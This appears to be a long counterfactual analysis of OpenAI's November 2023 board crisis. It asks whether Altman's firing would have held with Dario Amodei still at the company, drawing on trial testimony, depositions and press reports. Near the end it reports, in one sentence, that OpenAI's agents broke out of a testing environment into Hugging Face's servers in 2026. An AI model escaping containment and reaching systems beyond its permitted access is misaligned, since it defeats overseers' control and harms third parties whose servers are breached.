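After naming Mira Murati interim CEO and before replacing her with Emmett Shear, the directors approached Dario Amodei about the job. He was running Anthropic and turned them down. Had he still worked at OpenAI, they could have asked him before firing Altman, and he would have had no other company to run. This is the most appealing argument that Altman would have stayed fired, but it depends on whether Amodei would have wanted the job and whether Ilya Sutskever would have let him have it.

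### Murati's weekend in charge

Murati looked like a sensible choice because the staff knew her well as chief technology officer and she shared the directors' main complaint. In recorded testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she wanted Altman to manage better, whereas the directors wanted to remove him.

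Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the firing. Toner thought this was backwards because Murati herself had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". Both had a point, since the directors needed a respected insider to vouch for them and Murati wanted them to give the staff reasons, many of which had come from her.

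According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a machine-written summary of an AOL story about the trial, Tasha McCauley said Murati got cold feet after the employees revolted. Murati's own explanation, as Robertson and colleagues noted, was that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". McCauley had reason to blame Murati, because the plan relied on her and McCauley lost her seat when it failed. Murati now runs a competitor and had little reason to flatter Altman. She also testified that after his return he still put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

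By Sunday evening Murati was working to bring Altman back. They exchanged 78 text messages over the next 14 hours, and in Field's account they sound like allies. She had already rehired him, and told him that D'Angelo knew. She warned him that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night, "not me", and described Shear as "rando twitch guy". When Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the staff's letter, she said it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". On Monday her name was first on the letter, which complained, among other things, that the board had replaced her.

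Mira Murati, the insider the directors picked, agreed with much of their criticism but changed sides within about two days. They needed an internal successor who firmly wanted Altman gone. Amodei would have met that requirement, since he had written that Altman himself was OpenAI's problem.

### The approach to Anthropic

The Information identified four executives the board had approached about the job: Amodei, Shear, Nat Friedman, former head of the software-hosting site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* puts Amodei first, then Friedman and Wang, and last Shear, who accepted. Amodei was the only one of the four who had worked at OpenAI, and the directors seem to have started with the candidate most likely to impress researchers.

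The approach to Amodei became public on Monday 20 November. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that the board had raised a merger as part of its effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The source said Amodei quickly refused the job because of his position at Anthropic, and it was unclear whether anyone had seriously discussed the merger. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, by Dastin and Dugar of Reuters, then cited two people briefed on the matter who said Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. OpenAI would not comment, and the Reuters report has no comment from Anthropic.

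Sutskever gave a fuller account in his October 2025 deposition, when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him. He said Toner had told the other directors about the idea on a board call that weekend, probably on Saturday. Another call followed with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other Anthropic leader. He remembered the proposal as a merger in which Anthropic would join OpenAI "and take over its leadership". The Anthropic side was excited but mentioned practical obstacles, which he could not name, and the discussions ended very soon after they began. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. Asked why he did not want the merger, he said, "I just didn't want to." He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

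Toner objected as soon as the deposition became public. In a post that the Marketing AI Institute quotes, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", and she disagreed that anyone on the board had supported a merger. She was more favorable to the idea in the testimony that the jury saw in May 2026. Robertson and colleagues reported her saying that the directors had discussed both the merger and making Amodei chief executive, and that she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

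Vocolife's summary adds some details, which deserve caution because the summary is machine-written. According to it, the discussion took place in a late-night call, when OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign and Murati no longer wanted to be interim chief executive. It also says that former directors described the near-merger as "extremely risky", but does not identify who used the phrase.

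| Account | Who made contact | What the two sides discussed | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, November 2023, from one unnamed person | OpenAI's board | A merger, to persuade Amodei to replace Altman | Amodei quickly refused the job |
| Dastin and Dugar, November 2023, from two unnamed people | OpenAI's board | Amodei replacing Altman, and a possible merger | Amodei declined both |
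| Sutskever, under oath, October 2025 | Toner or Anthropic; he did not know which | Anthropic merging with OpenAI and leading it | Anthropic was excited but saw obstacles; Sutskever was against it and the other directors were warmer |
| Toner, on social media in 2025 and in testimony shown in 2026 | Not Toner | A merger, and Amodei as chief executive | Toner thought it worth considering, but denies that the other directors supported a merger |

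Nobody disputes that in the days after the firing, OpenAI's directors considered merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive, or that neither happened. The main disagreement is over who contacted whom. Sutskever learned of the proposal from Toner, so he would naturally have assumed that she had taken part in the contact, but she could have been passing on news of a call that someone else made. In that case, the caller could have been D'Angelo, McCauley, a go-between, or someone at Anthropic.

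The board probably initiated contact with Amodei. It was looking for a chief executive and approached at least three other people, so a call to him would be unsurprising, and both 2023 reports describe one. But their sources were anonymous, and anyone speaking for Anthropic would have wanted the public to know that OpenAI had approached them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether any director had heard from Anthropic that month, he said he had heard speculation but nothing definite.

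Toner had reason to play down her part, because earlier in the same deposition OpenAI's lawyer had linked her to Anthropic through Karnofsky and his wife. Sutskever had a large stake in OpenAI, which benefits from a story in which the directors nearly gave the company to a competitor. But he volunteered that he was unsure who had started it, which makes deliberate invention less likely. The two may also have meant different things by "supportive" when they described the board's mood. A director who hated the idea could easily have mistaken colleagues' willingness to listen for enthusiasm.

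It also matters whether Amodei was excited or quickly said no, because this is the best evidence of how he would have answered as an OpenAI employee. He may have liked the idea of running the two companies together and still refused to abandon one for the other. Combining them would probably have been difficult. Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic, as Dastin and Dugar noted, and both compete with Microsoft, whose money and computers OpenAI depended on. The three would have had to agree on terms over a weekend, while OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign.

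### What Amodei's presence would have changed

If Amodei had still been at OpenAI, the directors would not have had to negotiate a merger to appoint him, and he would have had no investors to consult or employees of his own to leave behind. The directors could have signed his appointment and Altman's dismissal together on Thursday and announced both on Friday.

Altman would also have lost a friend at the top of the company. On the worst night of the crisis, Murati, who was running OpenAI or had been until a few hours before, told him what the directors were planning and whom they had chosen, and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Amodei would not have sent Altman 78 messages, as Murati did, or rehired him. Murati might still have passed on what she heard, but she would have heard less and could not have acted as chief executive.

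Altman might have resisted his firing at least as much if Amodei had replaced him. He says he was ready to accept the firing until other people fought it, and on Sunday night he told Murati he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". Mowshowitz doubts this, citing the New Yorker's reporting. Even if Altman meant it, he would have found it harder to walk away with Amodei in his place, because he had once accused Amodei of plotting against him and would have seen the appointment as proof.

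If Anthropic's founders had never left, the directors would also not have had the option of merging with Anthropic. The merger was enormously risky, but it was the only option that did not depend on persuading OpenAI's staff to stay. Even if most of them had gone to Microsoft, the merged company would still have had Anthropic's people and the Claude models. Without Anthropic, a walkout would have emptied the only laboratory the directors had.

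If Amodei had stayed at OpenAI, he would have been a less impressive candidate than he actually was by November 2023, when he had been a chief executive for nearly three years and had raised money from two of the largest companies in the world. He would have been a head of research who had never run a company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and that success makes it easy to overestimate how strong a candidate he would have been in 2023. The directors would have had to judge him on how he ran research and how he got on with colleagues, and his dealings with Brockman had gone badly.

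His sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, might have made up for some of this by taking over much of the management. But if the directors had put a brother and sister in charge, with Daniela's husband perhaps still on the board, Altman's supporters would have called it a family takeover, and many employees would have agreed.

### On unchanged terms

If Amodei had kept his old job, he and Sutskever would have continued to direct research together, both reporting to Altman. Sutskever would have been the main obstacle to Amodei's promotion to CEO. All four directors had to sign the document that fired Altman, which also named his successor, so Sutskever could have refused to sign if he objected to the choice.

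He objected to a merger and to the demands Amodei made in 2020, but he never said he would have refused to work under Amodei. Still, he thought it unfair for Amodei to run all of research, so he probably would not have wanted Amodei to run all of OpenAI.

Sutskever's memo accused Altman, among other things, of undermining him and setting Jakub Pachocki, then a senior researcher, against him. Asked how Altman had lied, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would run. If Sutskever felt threatened by a more junior colleague, he would hardly have felt safer with Amodei, his equal and rival, as chief executive.

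Sutskever did not talk as if a better person were waiting to take over. At his deposition he said that the person in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it possible, but very hard, for a saint to get the job. He was speaking two years after the crisis, which may have made him more cynical. In 2023 he wanted Altman out and, as far as anyone knows, was content with Murati as the replacement.

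One way for the directors to get round Sutskever was to name Murati interim chief executive, as they really did, and choose a permanent one later. If the old bylaws on meetings still applied, a majority at a meeting could then have appointed Amodei without Sutskever's vote. But Murati would again have been running the company during the decisive days. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo would also have been hiding their intentions from Sutskever, whose memo had made their case against Altman. Altman was good at finding out what people had said behind one another's backs, and he would have told Sutskever.

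A bargain would have been more promising, with Amodei becoming chief executive and Sutskever taking sole charge of the research they used to share. That would have given Sutskever more control over research than he had under Altman. But he would have had to trust Amodei's word, and both had learned at OpenAI that private promises about who ran research could be broken.

Murati was promoted after Amodei left. Without that promotion, she might have been too junior to replace Altman, leaving the directors with nobody but Amodei to offer Sutskever. He might then have accepted Amodei as the least bad choice, or decided that keeping Altman was better.

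Whether Amodei could have replaced Altman also depends on why he had stayed at OpenAI. If he had made peace with Altman, he would probably have reacted as Murati did, criticizing him in private but dismayed by his firing. If he had stayed only because he had nowhere else to go, he would have gladly taken the job, but his colleagues would have known for years that he resented Altman.

### On Amodei's terms

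If Altman had granted Amodei's demands, Amodei would have been the natural successor. The researchers would already have worked for him, the directors would have dealt with him directly for three years, and Brockman would have been gone or kept away from his work. The board could have made him interim chief executive by adding only products and finance to what he already ran.

Sutskever might have resigned over the original deal, and his successor on the board, quite possibly a friend of Altman's, would then have had the deciding vote. If Sutskever had stayed, he would have had a good reason to keep Altman as CEO, since firing Altman would probably have given Amodei even more power over Sutskever.

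The larger difficulty is that everyone would have seen the firing as the directors picking a winner between Altman, with his followers in products, and Amodei, with his in research. The Information remarked in 2023 that Amodei made some sense as a choice because the company was divided over safety, but the same division would have made him a difficult one. The directors said they fired Altman because he had not been candid with them, and they promised "a seamless transition". Murati made that promise plausible because she had spent years turning the company's research into products. Amodei had written that three quarters of an ideal AI company's effort should go to the public good. With him in charge, few employees would have believed that the dispute was only about honesty, or that their work would go on as before.

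Outsiders quickly saw a faction at work even without Amodei. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote after that weekend that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. He had money at stake and wanted Altman back. But the board had chosen OpenAI's own chief technology officer to run the company, and then a co-founder of Twitch. If it had chosen Amodei, whose brother-in-law Holden Karnofsky ran a foundation that was among the movement's main funders, Khosla would have had a much stronger argument.

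Amodei might have defended the board's decision better than Murati or Shear did. By McCauley's account, Altman and Brockman were already telling staff about "an evil coup", and neither Murati nor Shear answered them. Amodei could have told the researchers in person on Friday afternoon what Altman had done to him, with dates. Some would have thought him a usurper, but the people who had worked for him for years could at least have asked him questions. Shear was a stranger who had to start by finding out why the board had hired him.

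### After an early removal

If the directors had dismissed Altman in 2020 or 2021, they would have chosen a successor under much less pressure, with no ChatGPT to keep running and time to talk to candidates. Amodei would not have been the obvious choice, however. Brockman and Sutskever were co-founders with at least as good a claim, and in the accounts of what Amodei wanted in 2020, he never asked for Altman's job.

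A cautious board might therefore have hired an outside chief executive who would leave research to Amodei and Sutskever and keep Brockman away from them. That person could easily have been gone within a year. If the directors had fired Altman mainly because the founders demanded it, Amodei would have had a stronger claim to the job than an outsider, and Brockman would probably have left with Altman.

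If Amodei had replaced Altman before November 2023, Altman could have started a competitor, as Amodei did in reality. Altman is widely acknowledged to be good at raising money, and he could have taken Brockman with him. By November 2023, OpenAI would have lost people to Altman's company, and its board would have had no reason to seek a new chief executive unless Amodei had disappointed it.

### Whether Amodei would have said yes

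The only reported reason for Amodei's refusal in 2023 is his position at Anthropic, which would not have existed in this scenario. His demands in 2020 are better evidence of whether he would have accepted. He had wanted to report directly to the board, as a chief executive does, and he could not work with Brockman, who resigned on the day of the firing. Replacing Altman after Brockman's resignation would have met both demands.

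Amodei's later explanation for leaving OpenAI also suggests he might have accepted the job. He said in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and as chief executive he would have set the vision himself. If Sutskever was right about the excitement on the call, Amodei was tempted even though taking the job meant merging his own company with a rival during a revolt.

Amodei might have hesitated over the terms. He would have been working for directors who had just dismissed his predecessor without warning and could do the same to him. Stokel-Walker reports that at Anthropic an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors, but the founders retain 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. OpenAI's chief executive had no comparable protection. Amodei would at least have asked for a seat on the board, as Altman had held, and perhaps for a say in who filled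 the empty ones. Toner and her colleagues had failed for months to agree with Altman's side on new directors, and would not have been eager to give that choice to another chief executive.

Amodei would have had less to lose than Murati if the attempt to replace Altman failed. She could expect to work for Altman again, and within two weeks she was back as his chief technology officer. If Altman had returned, Amodei could not have worked for him again. He would have left with his sister and whoever would follow them, and founded something like Anthropic at the end of 2023, when investors were far keener on AI than they had been in 2021. So he would probably have accepted the job, provided Sutskever had first signed the document removing Altman.

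## Whether staff and Microsoft would have accepted the firing

Emmett Shear ran OpenAI for about two days, and by his first morning most of his employees were threatening to leave. Dario Amodei could have ended up in the same position. To keep the job, he would have needed much of the staff to keep working and Microsoft to keep paying for their computers. The directors lost both within three days of the firing, which is the main reason they agreed to bring Altman back.

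### The staff letter

The letter came out a few hours after Microsoft's offer. According to time stamps in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, news that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft broke at 12:17 a.m. in California on Monday 20 November, and news of the letter followed at 6:49 a.m. Employees had been working on the letter overnight, and the offer let them write that Microsoft had a job for each of them.

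The signers told the directors that the way they had fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board had "undermined our mission and company". CNN's Brian Fung reported that they accused the directors of giving too little evidence for the claim that Altman had not been candid, and of negotiating in bad faith with the executives. They also objected to the directors replacing Murati within two days. They wanted the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and then all resign, including Sutskever, who was one of the signers.

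The threat was worded a little more softly than the headlines. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text, in which the signers say they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and then that they will do so "imminently" unless the directors meet their demands.

Neowin counted nearly 500 signatures, OODA Loop counted 505, and a later version of Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave more than 730. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), citing people with direct knowledge, put the total at 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday. Other final counts range from 745 to just over 750. By any of these final counts, about 97% of the company signed and 20 to 25 people did not.

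About two thirds of the staff had signed by early morning, and another 240 or so signed during the day, when they could see that most of their colleagues already had. Some of the latecomers had been asleep. Others may have had doubts but decided that refusing would only make them conspicuous. In December 2023 employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider described such pressure. By their account, long-serving staff with the most money at stake had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign, and hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft. Anonymous employees looking back may exaggerate their own reluctance. But their account fits with Murati's name heading the list, as Field noted, even though she had supplied much of the case against Altman. A junior engineer unsure what to think would have seen that the company's last chief executive had signed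 first.

Most of the complaints in the letter were about the directors' conduct over the weekend, not the decision to fire Altman. If Amodei had been chief executive from the first day, the directors would not have had to replace Murati, and he might have explained some of the reasons for the firing that they left out. But the signers also wanted Altman back, and better conduct by the board would not necessarily have changed that.

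### What the employees stood to lose

Nearly everyone at OpenAI had a financial reason to sign the employee letter. When the directors fired Altman, a pending tender offer led by Thrive Capital valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation in a similar sale earlier in 2023. For many employees it was the first chance to turn shares into a large amount of cash, and the buyers could still withdraw. If OpenAI had collapsed, the shares would have been worth very little.

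Nobody has published how much equity a typical employee held, but the trial gave two clues. The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had estimated it would cost nearly $25 billion to hire Altman, his leadership team and many of the staff, and to match their pay and shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the offer at up to $29 billion. Divided among 770 people, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each, but that average is misleading because co-founders and executives held far more than everyone else.

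The other clue is the stake held by Josh Achiam, a researcher who had been at OpenAI since its early years. He agreed in court that it was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar, and other reports of the trial put it above $50 million. By then investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times as much as in November 2023. If he had held the same shares throughout, they would have been worth roughly $1 million to $5 million during the crisis. About half the staff had joined in 2023 and presumably had less, but for most of them the shares were still probably worth more than several years' salary.

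Money does not explain everyone's conduct. Sutskever was one of the largest equity holders, but when Musk's lawyer asked him in October 2025 whether he had worried that weekend about losing his stake, he said he had not. Altman held no shares.

The founders would have owned shares too, and so would any researchers loyal to them. Such people had nothing to lose by signing the staff letter and would have put their savings at risk by refusing. Amodei's best answer would have been to promise on the first day that the tender offer would go ahead. But he could not have kept that promise without the investors, and The Irish Times reported that by Monday the venture capitalists were backing the staff and looking into legal options. OpenAI completed the sale a few months later, under Altman. In May 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) described the company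 as worth $80 billion.

### What Microsoft wanted

Nadella quickly began preparing for a mass departure. By Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, according to documents that Musk's lawyers showed in court. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, quotes him as saying he did not want Altman and Brockman to start a separate company, or recruiters to poach the employees. Hayden Field, in The Verge's courtroom notes, quotes him as saying, "I just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band".

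Nadella said he made the offer because employees were planning to quit en masse. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and so gave Altman more leverage. Both are probably right. Employees were already talking of leaving, and once Nadella gave them somewhere to go, many more of them could threaten it. Toner said the offer had "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The directors had been weighing a damaged OpenAI without Altman against an OpenAI with him. Now they also had to consider that the same people might do the same work inside Microsoft, with no charity in control.

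Nadella was testifying for a company that Musk was suing, and he had reason to present himself as a rescuer. He denied demanding Altman's return, and there is some support for this in his announcement that he was hiring Altman, where he also wrote that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. He was ready to deal with whoever ended up with the engineers. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have carried on with OpenAI's staff even without the company.

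The talks about a new board are the best guide to how Nadella would have treated Amodei. GeekWire reported that he objected to two candidates, former Google cloud head Diane Greene and former Amazon director Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Microsoft proposed 13 or 14 names of its own. OpenAI chose none of them at first, but later appointed one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann. Nadella said the board could have ignored his views. He had suggested mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

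Nadella therefore cared about competitors and stability. On competitors, Amodei would have been a more acceptable chief executive than he was in reality, because he would not have had Google and Amazon as backers if he had never left. Nadella might still have expected a difficult partner, since Amodei had been furious in 2019 about the clause that let Microsoft block a merger. But in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so Nadella can work with him when it benefits Microsoft.

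Nadella would still have wanted Altman. He feared that Altman and Brockman would start a new company, and Amodei's appointment would have made that more likely. Microsoft would probably have kept its contract with OpenAI under Amodei while opening the same laboratory for Altman within Microsoft. If a hundred employees had joined him, OpenAI could have survived. If 700 had, little of OpenAI would have remained for Microsoft to work with. Whether Microsoft accepted the firing would therefore have depended mostly on whether the staff did.

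### Toner's answer to the executives

According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's executives told the directors at a meeting after the firing that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent, though Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. In their letter, the staff quoted her as saying that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

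She had a good case on paper. The investors had accepted that they might lose everything, and the merge-and-assist clause already committed OpenAI to stop competing in some circumstances. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He had voted for the firing because he distrusted Altman, and he was not prepared to lose OpenAI over it.

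It was a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs and savings were at stake, and the executives made sure everyone heard it. Amodei would have agreed with the principle more than most, since the merge clause had been his first demand in 2019, but he would have been less likely to say it that weekend because he would have been trying to keep the company alive.

The founders could have helped the directors in a simpler way, by disagreeing with the other executives. The executives' warning was convincing because all of them gave it. If the head of research and the vice president of safety and policy had told the directors that they were staying, the others could still have predicted chaos, but their claim that OpenAI would be destroyed would have been open to dispute. The staff would have heard about that disagreement too.

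### How the safety staff behaved

Several people who worked on safety sided with Altman, or at least against the board. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team OpenAI had set up that summer to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever signed the letter, and on the Monday Leike wrote publicly that the board should resign. Lilian Weng, who ran the safety systems team, was among the first dozen names on the letter. Only 20 to 25 people in the whole company refused to sign, so most of the other safety staff must have signed too.

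Nearly all of these employees signed the letter, though they knew the arguments about dangerous AI and some shared the directors' worries about Altman. They could have refused without wrecking their careers, because Anthropic existed and would have been glad to hire them. Their signatures are the strongest evidence against the idea that a larger safety faction would have kept the firing from being reversed.

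Rosie Campbell's testimony for Musk in 2026 complicates this. She told the jury she had signed only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. At the time she saw his return as the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. This explanation suited her, since having signed for Altman was awkward for a witness against him, but it is still sensible. The first interim chief executive wanted Altman back and the second was a stranger, so a safety researcher had no other leadership at OpenAI to be loyal to.

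Later events suggest that she was not the only one with reservations. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other, and Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products. Goldman wrote that the unity of six months earlier looked like a distant memory. Campbell told the jury that OpenAI had got rid of both its long-term safety teams and that about half of hers had left rather than take another job there. People who left within a few months were probably not devoted to Altman in the first place. That doesn't mean they would have defied him in November 2023, when the whole company was deciding at once whether to leave or stay.

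Amodei would have given people like Campbell a third choice besides working under Altman at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Whether staff accepted the firing would have depended on how many took it.

### How many might have refused

About a dozen people left OpenAI for Anthropic around the start of 2021, out of a staff of perhaps 150. The table adds them, and others who might have come with them, to the 25 or so who actually did not sign. The figures are rough, and each row counts everyone added as refusing to sign.

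| Assumption | Refusing to sign | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 25 | 770 | 3% |
| The dozen who left are still there | 37 | 782 | 5% |
| Their circle has grown fivefold, as the company did | 85 | 830 | 10% |
| Everyone who worked at Anthropic in mid-2023, about 160 people, is at OpenAI instead | 185 | 930 | 20% |

The last row is close to the highest share this method can produce, because some of Anthropic's employees would never have worked at OpenAI, and some of those who did would have signed out of loyalty to Altman or to protect their shares. The share could rise much above 20% only if some people who signed in reality had refused. If one signer in five had been in Campbell's position and had trusted Amodei to hold OpenAI together, another 149 people would have stayed, making 334 out of 930, or 36%.

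Losing two thirds of its staff would have put OpenAI in desperate trouble, and it had to keep ChatGPT running for about 100 million people a week. But the remaining 334 people, including the head of research and many of those who trained the models, would still have been a serious laboratory with OpenAI's name and models. Anthropic had about 160 employees when it released Claude 2 in July 2023. The directors could have faced the threat of resignations from a stronger position. They might have lost most of ChatGPT's engineers to Microsoft and judged, as Toner did, that the mission could survive it.

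If respected researchers had publicly refused to sign early on Monday, employees who signed because everyone else was signing might have waited. The effect could have been large, but the refusals could also have led more people to sign. Open conflict between two camps would have frightened people with shares to sell, and many would have blamed Amodei for it.

The outcome depends heavily on the terms on which the founders stayed. On unchanged terms, Amodei would have shared the research staff with Sutskever, under Altman, and the second or third row seems about right. Ninety per cent of the company would still have signed, and Altman would very likely have returned. On Amodei's terms, he would have hired or promoted many of the researchers himself, including some who in reality owed their rise to Altman. Jakub Pachocki, who resigned on the evening of the firing, might have spent three years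 working for Amodei. A refusal rate between 20% and 36% is then believable, with researchers over-represented among those who refused. That would not have made the firing safe, but it would have given Altman's side reason to negotiate, and Altman might have ended up with a new company and one or two hundred followers.

Resistance to an early removal would have been weaker. In 2020, OpenAI had a fifth of its 2023 staff, its shares were worth far less, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion rather than $13 billion. The dozen who left for Anthropic made up about 8% of the company. Employees had stopped a plan in 2017 by talking of resignation, but in 2020 they had no buyer waiting for their shares and no rival employer offering to hire them all.

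### Without Anthropic to turn to

If Anthropic's founders had never left OpenAI, customers and employees would have had one fewer place to go. More than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic during the crisis. Without it, most would have looked to Google or to Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Customers who moved to Microsoft would have given Nadella, and therefore Altman, more leverage.

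Anthropic's absence would have had the opposite effect on safety-minded employees. In reality, those who disliked both Altman and Microsoft could go to Anthropic, which made it easier to give up on OpenAI. Without that option, they would have had more reason to stay and fight for OpenAI under Amodei. Refusing to follow Altman would also have been riskier, because if he had returned, they could not have left for a job at Amodei's company. On balance, Anthropic's absence would probably have helped the directors a little with researchers and hurt them with customers.

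### What the staff could do in 2026

OpenAI employees have since tried to influence the company again, this time over safety and politics. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, staff at several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Of the 1,171 signers, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed.

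A safety faction of 394 is larger than any in the table, though the company has also grown several times over. But the signers were making a request of the government, and none of them had to threaten to resign. Signing also took little courage because the chief scientist agreed with them, whereas refusing to sign the employee letter in November 2023 meant opposing nearly all of management.

OpenAI employees did get Brockman to back down over a political donation. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the fund expected another $25 million in 2026. Employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June Brockman told them on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan,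 2026), which cites the New York Times. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had previewed the post to staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Some employees then pooled more than $200,000 for a rival fund. Leading the Future could do without the second donation, since the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million.

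At the end of September OpenAI fired three of its safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says managers told him, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says much the same. Wang says she was fired for having access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), but it has not given details. Each side has an obvious interest in its own account, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

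Wang warned that unless the employees "take a stand now" others would follow. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a debate on social media and inside the company, a much weaker response than in November 2023, when 745 people threatened to leave. Korbak, Wang and Balesni ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that employees had posted during the 2023 crisis to get Altman back. It worked then because the staff, the investors and Microsoft all wanted him back. It has so far changed nothing about the dismissal of the three safety researchers, which put no tender offer at risk and did not lead Nadella to intervene.

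Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026 shows another way safety researchers can gain influence. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Staff did not force the appointment, which came after a summer of incidents and three days before Altman promised wider access for outside evaluators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes that promise as a response to safety concerns. About a month after Christiano joined, the three fired employees addressed their letter to his committee, among others. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but it stood by the dismissals.
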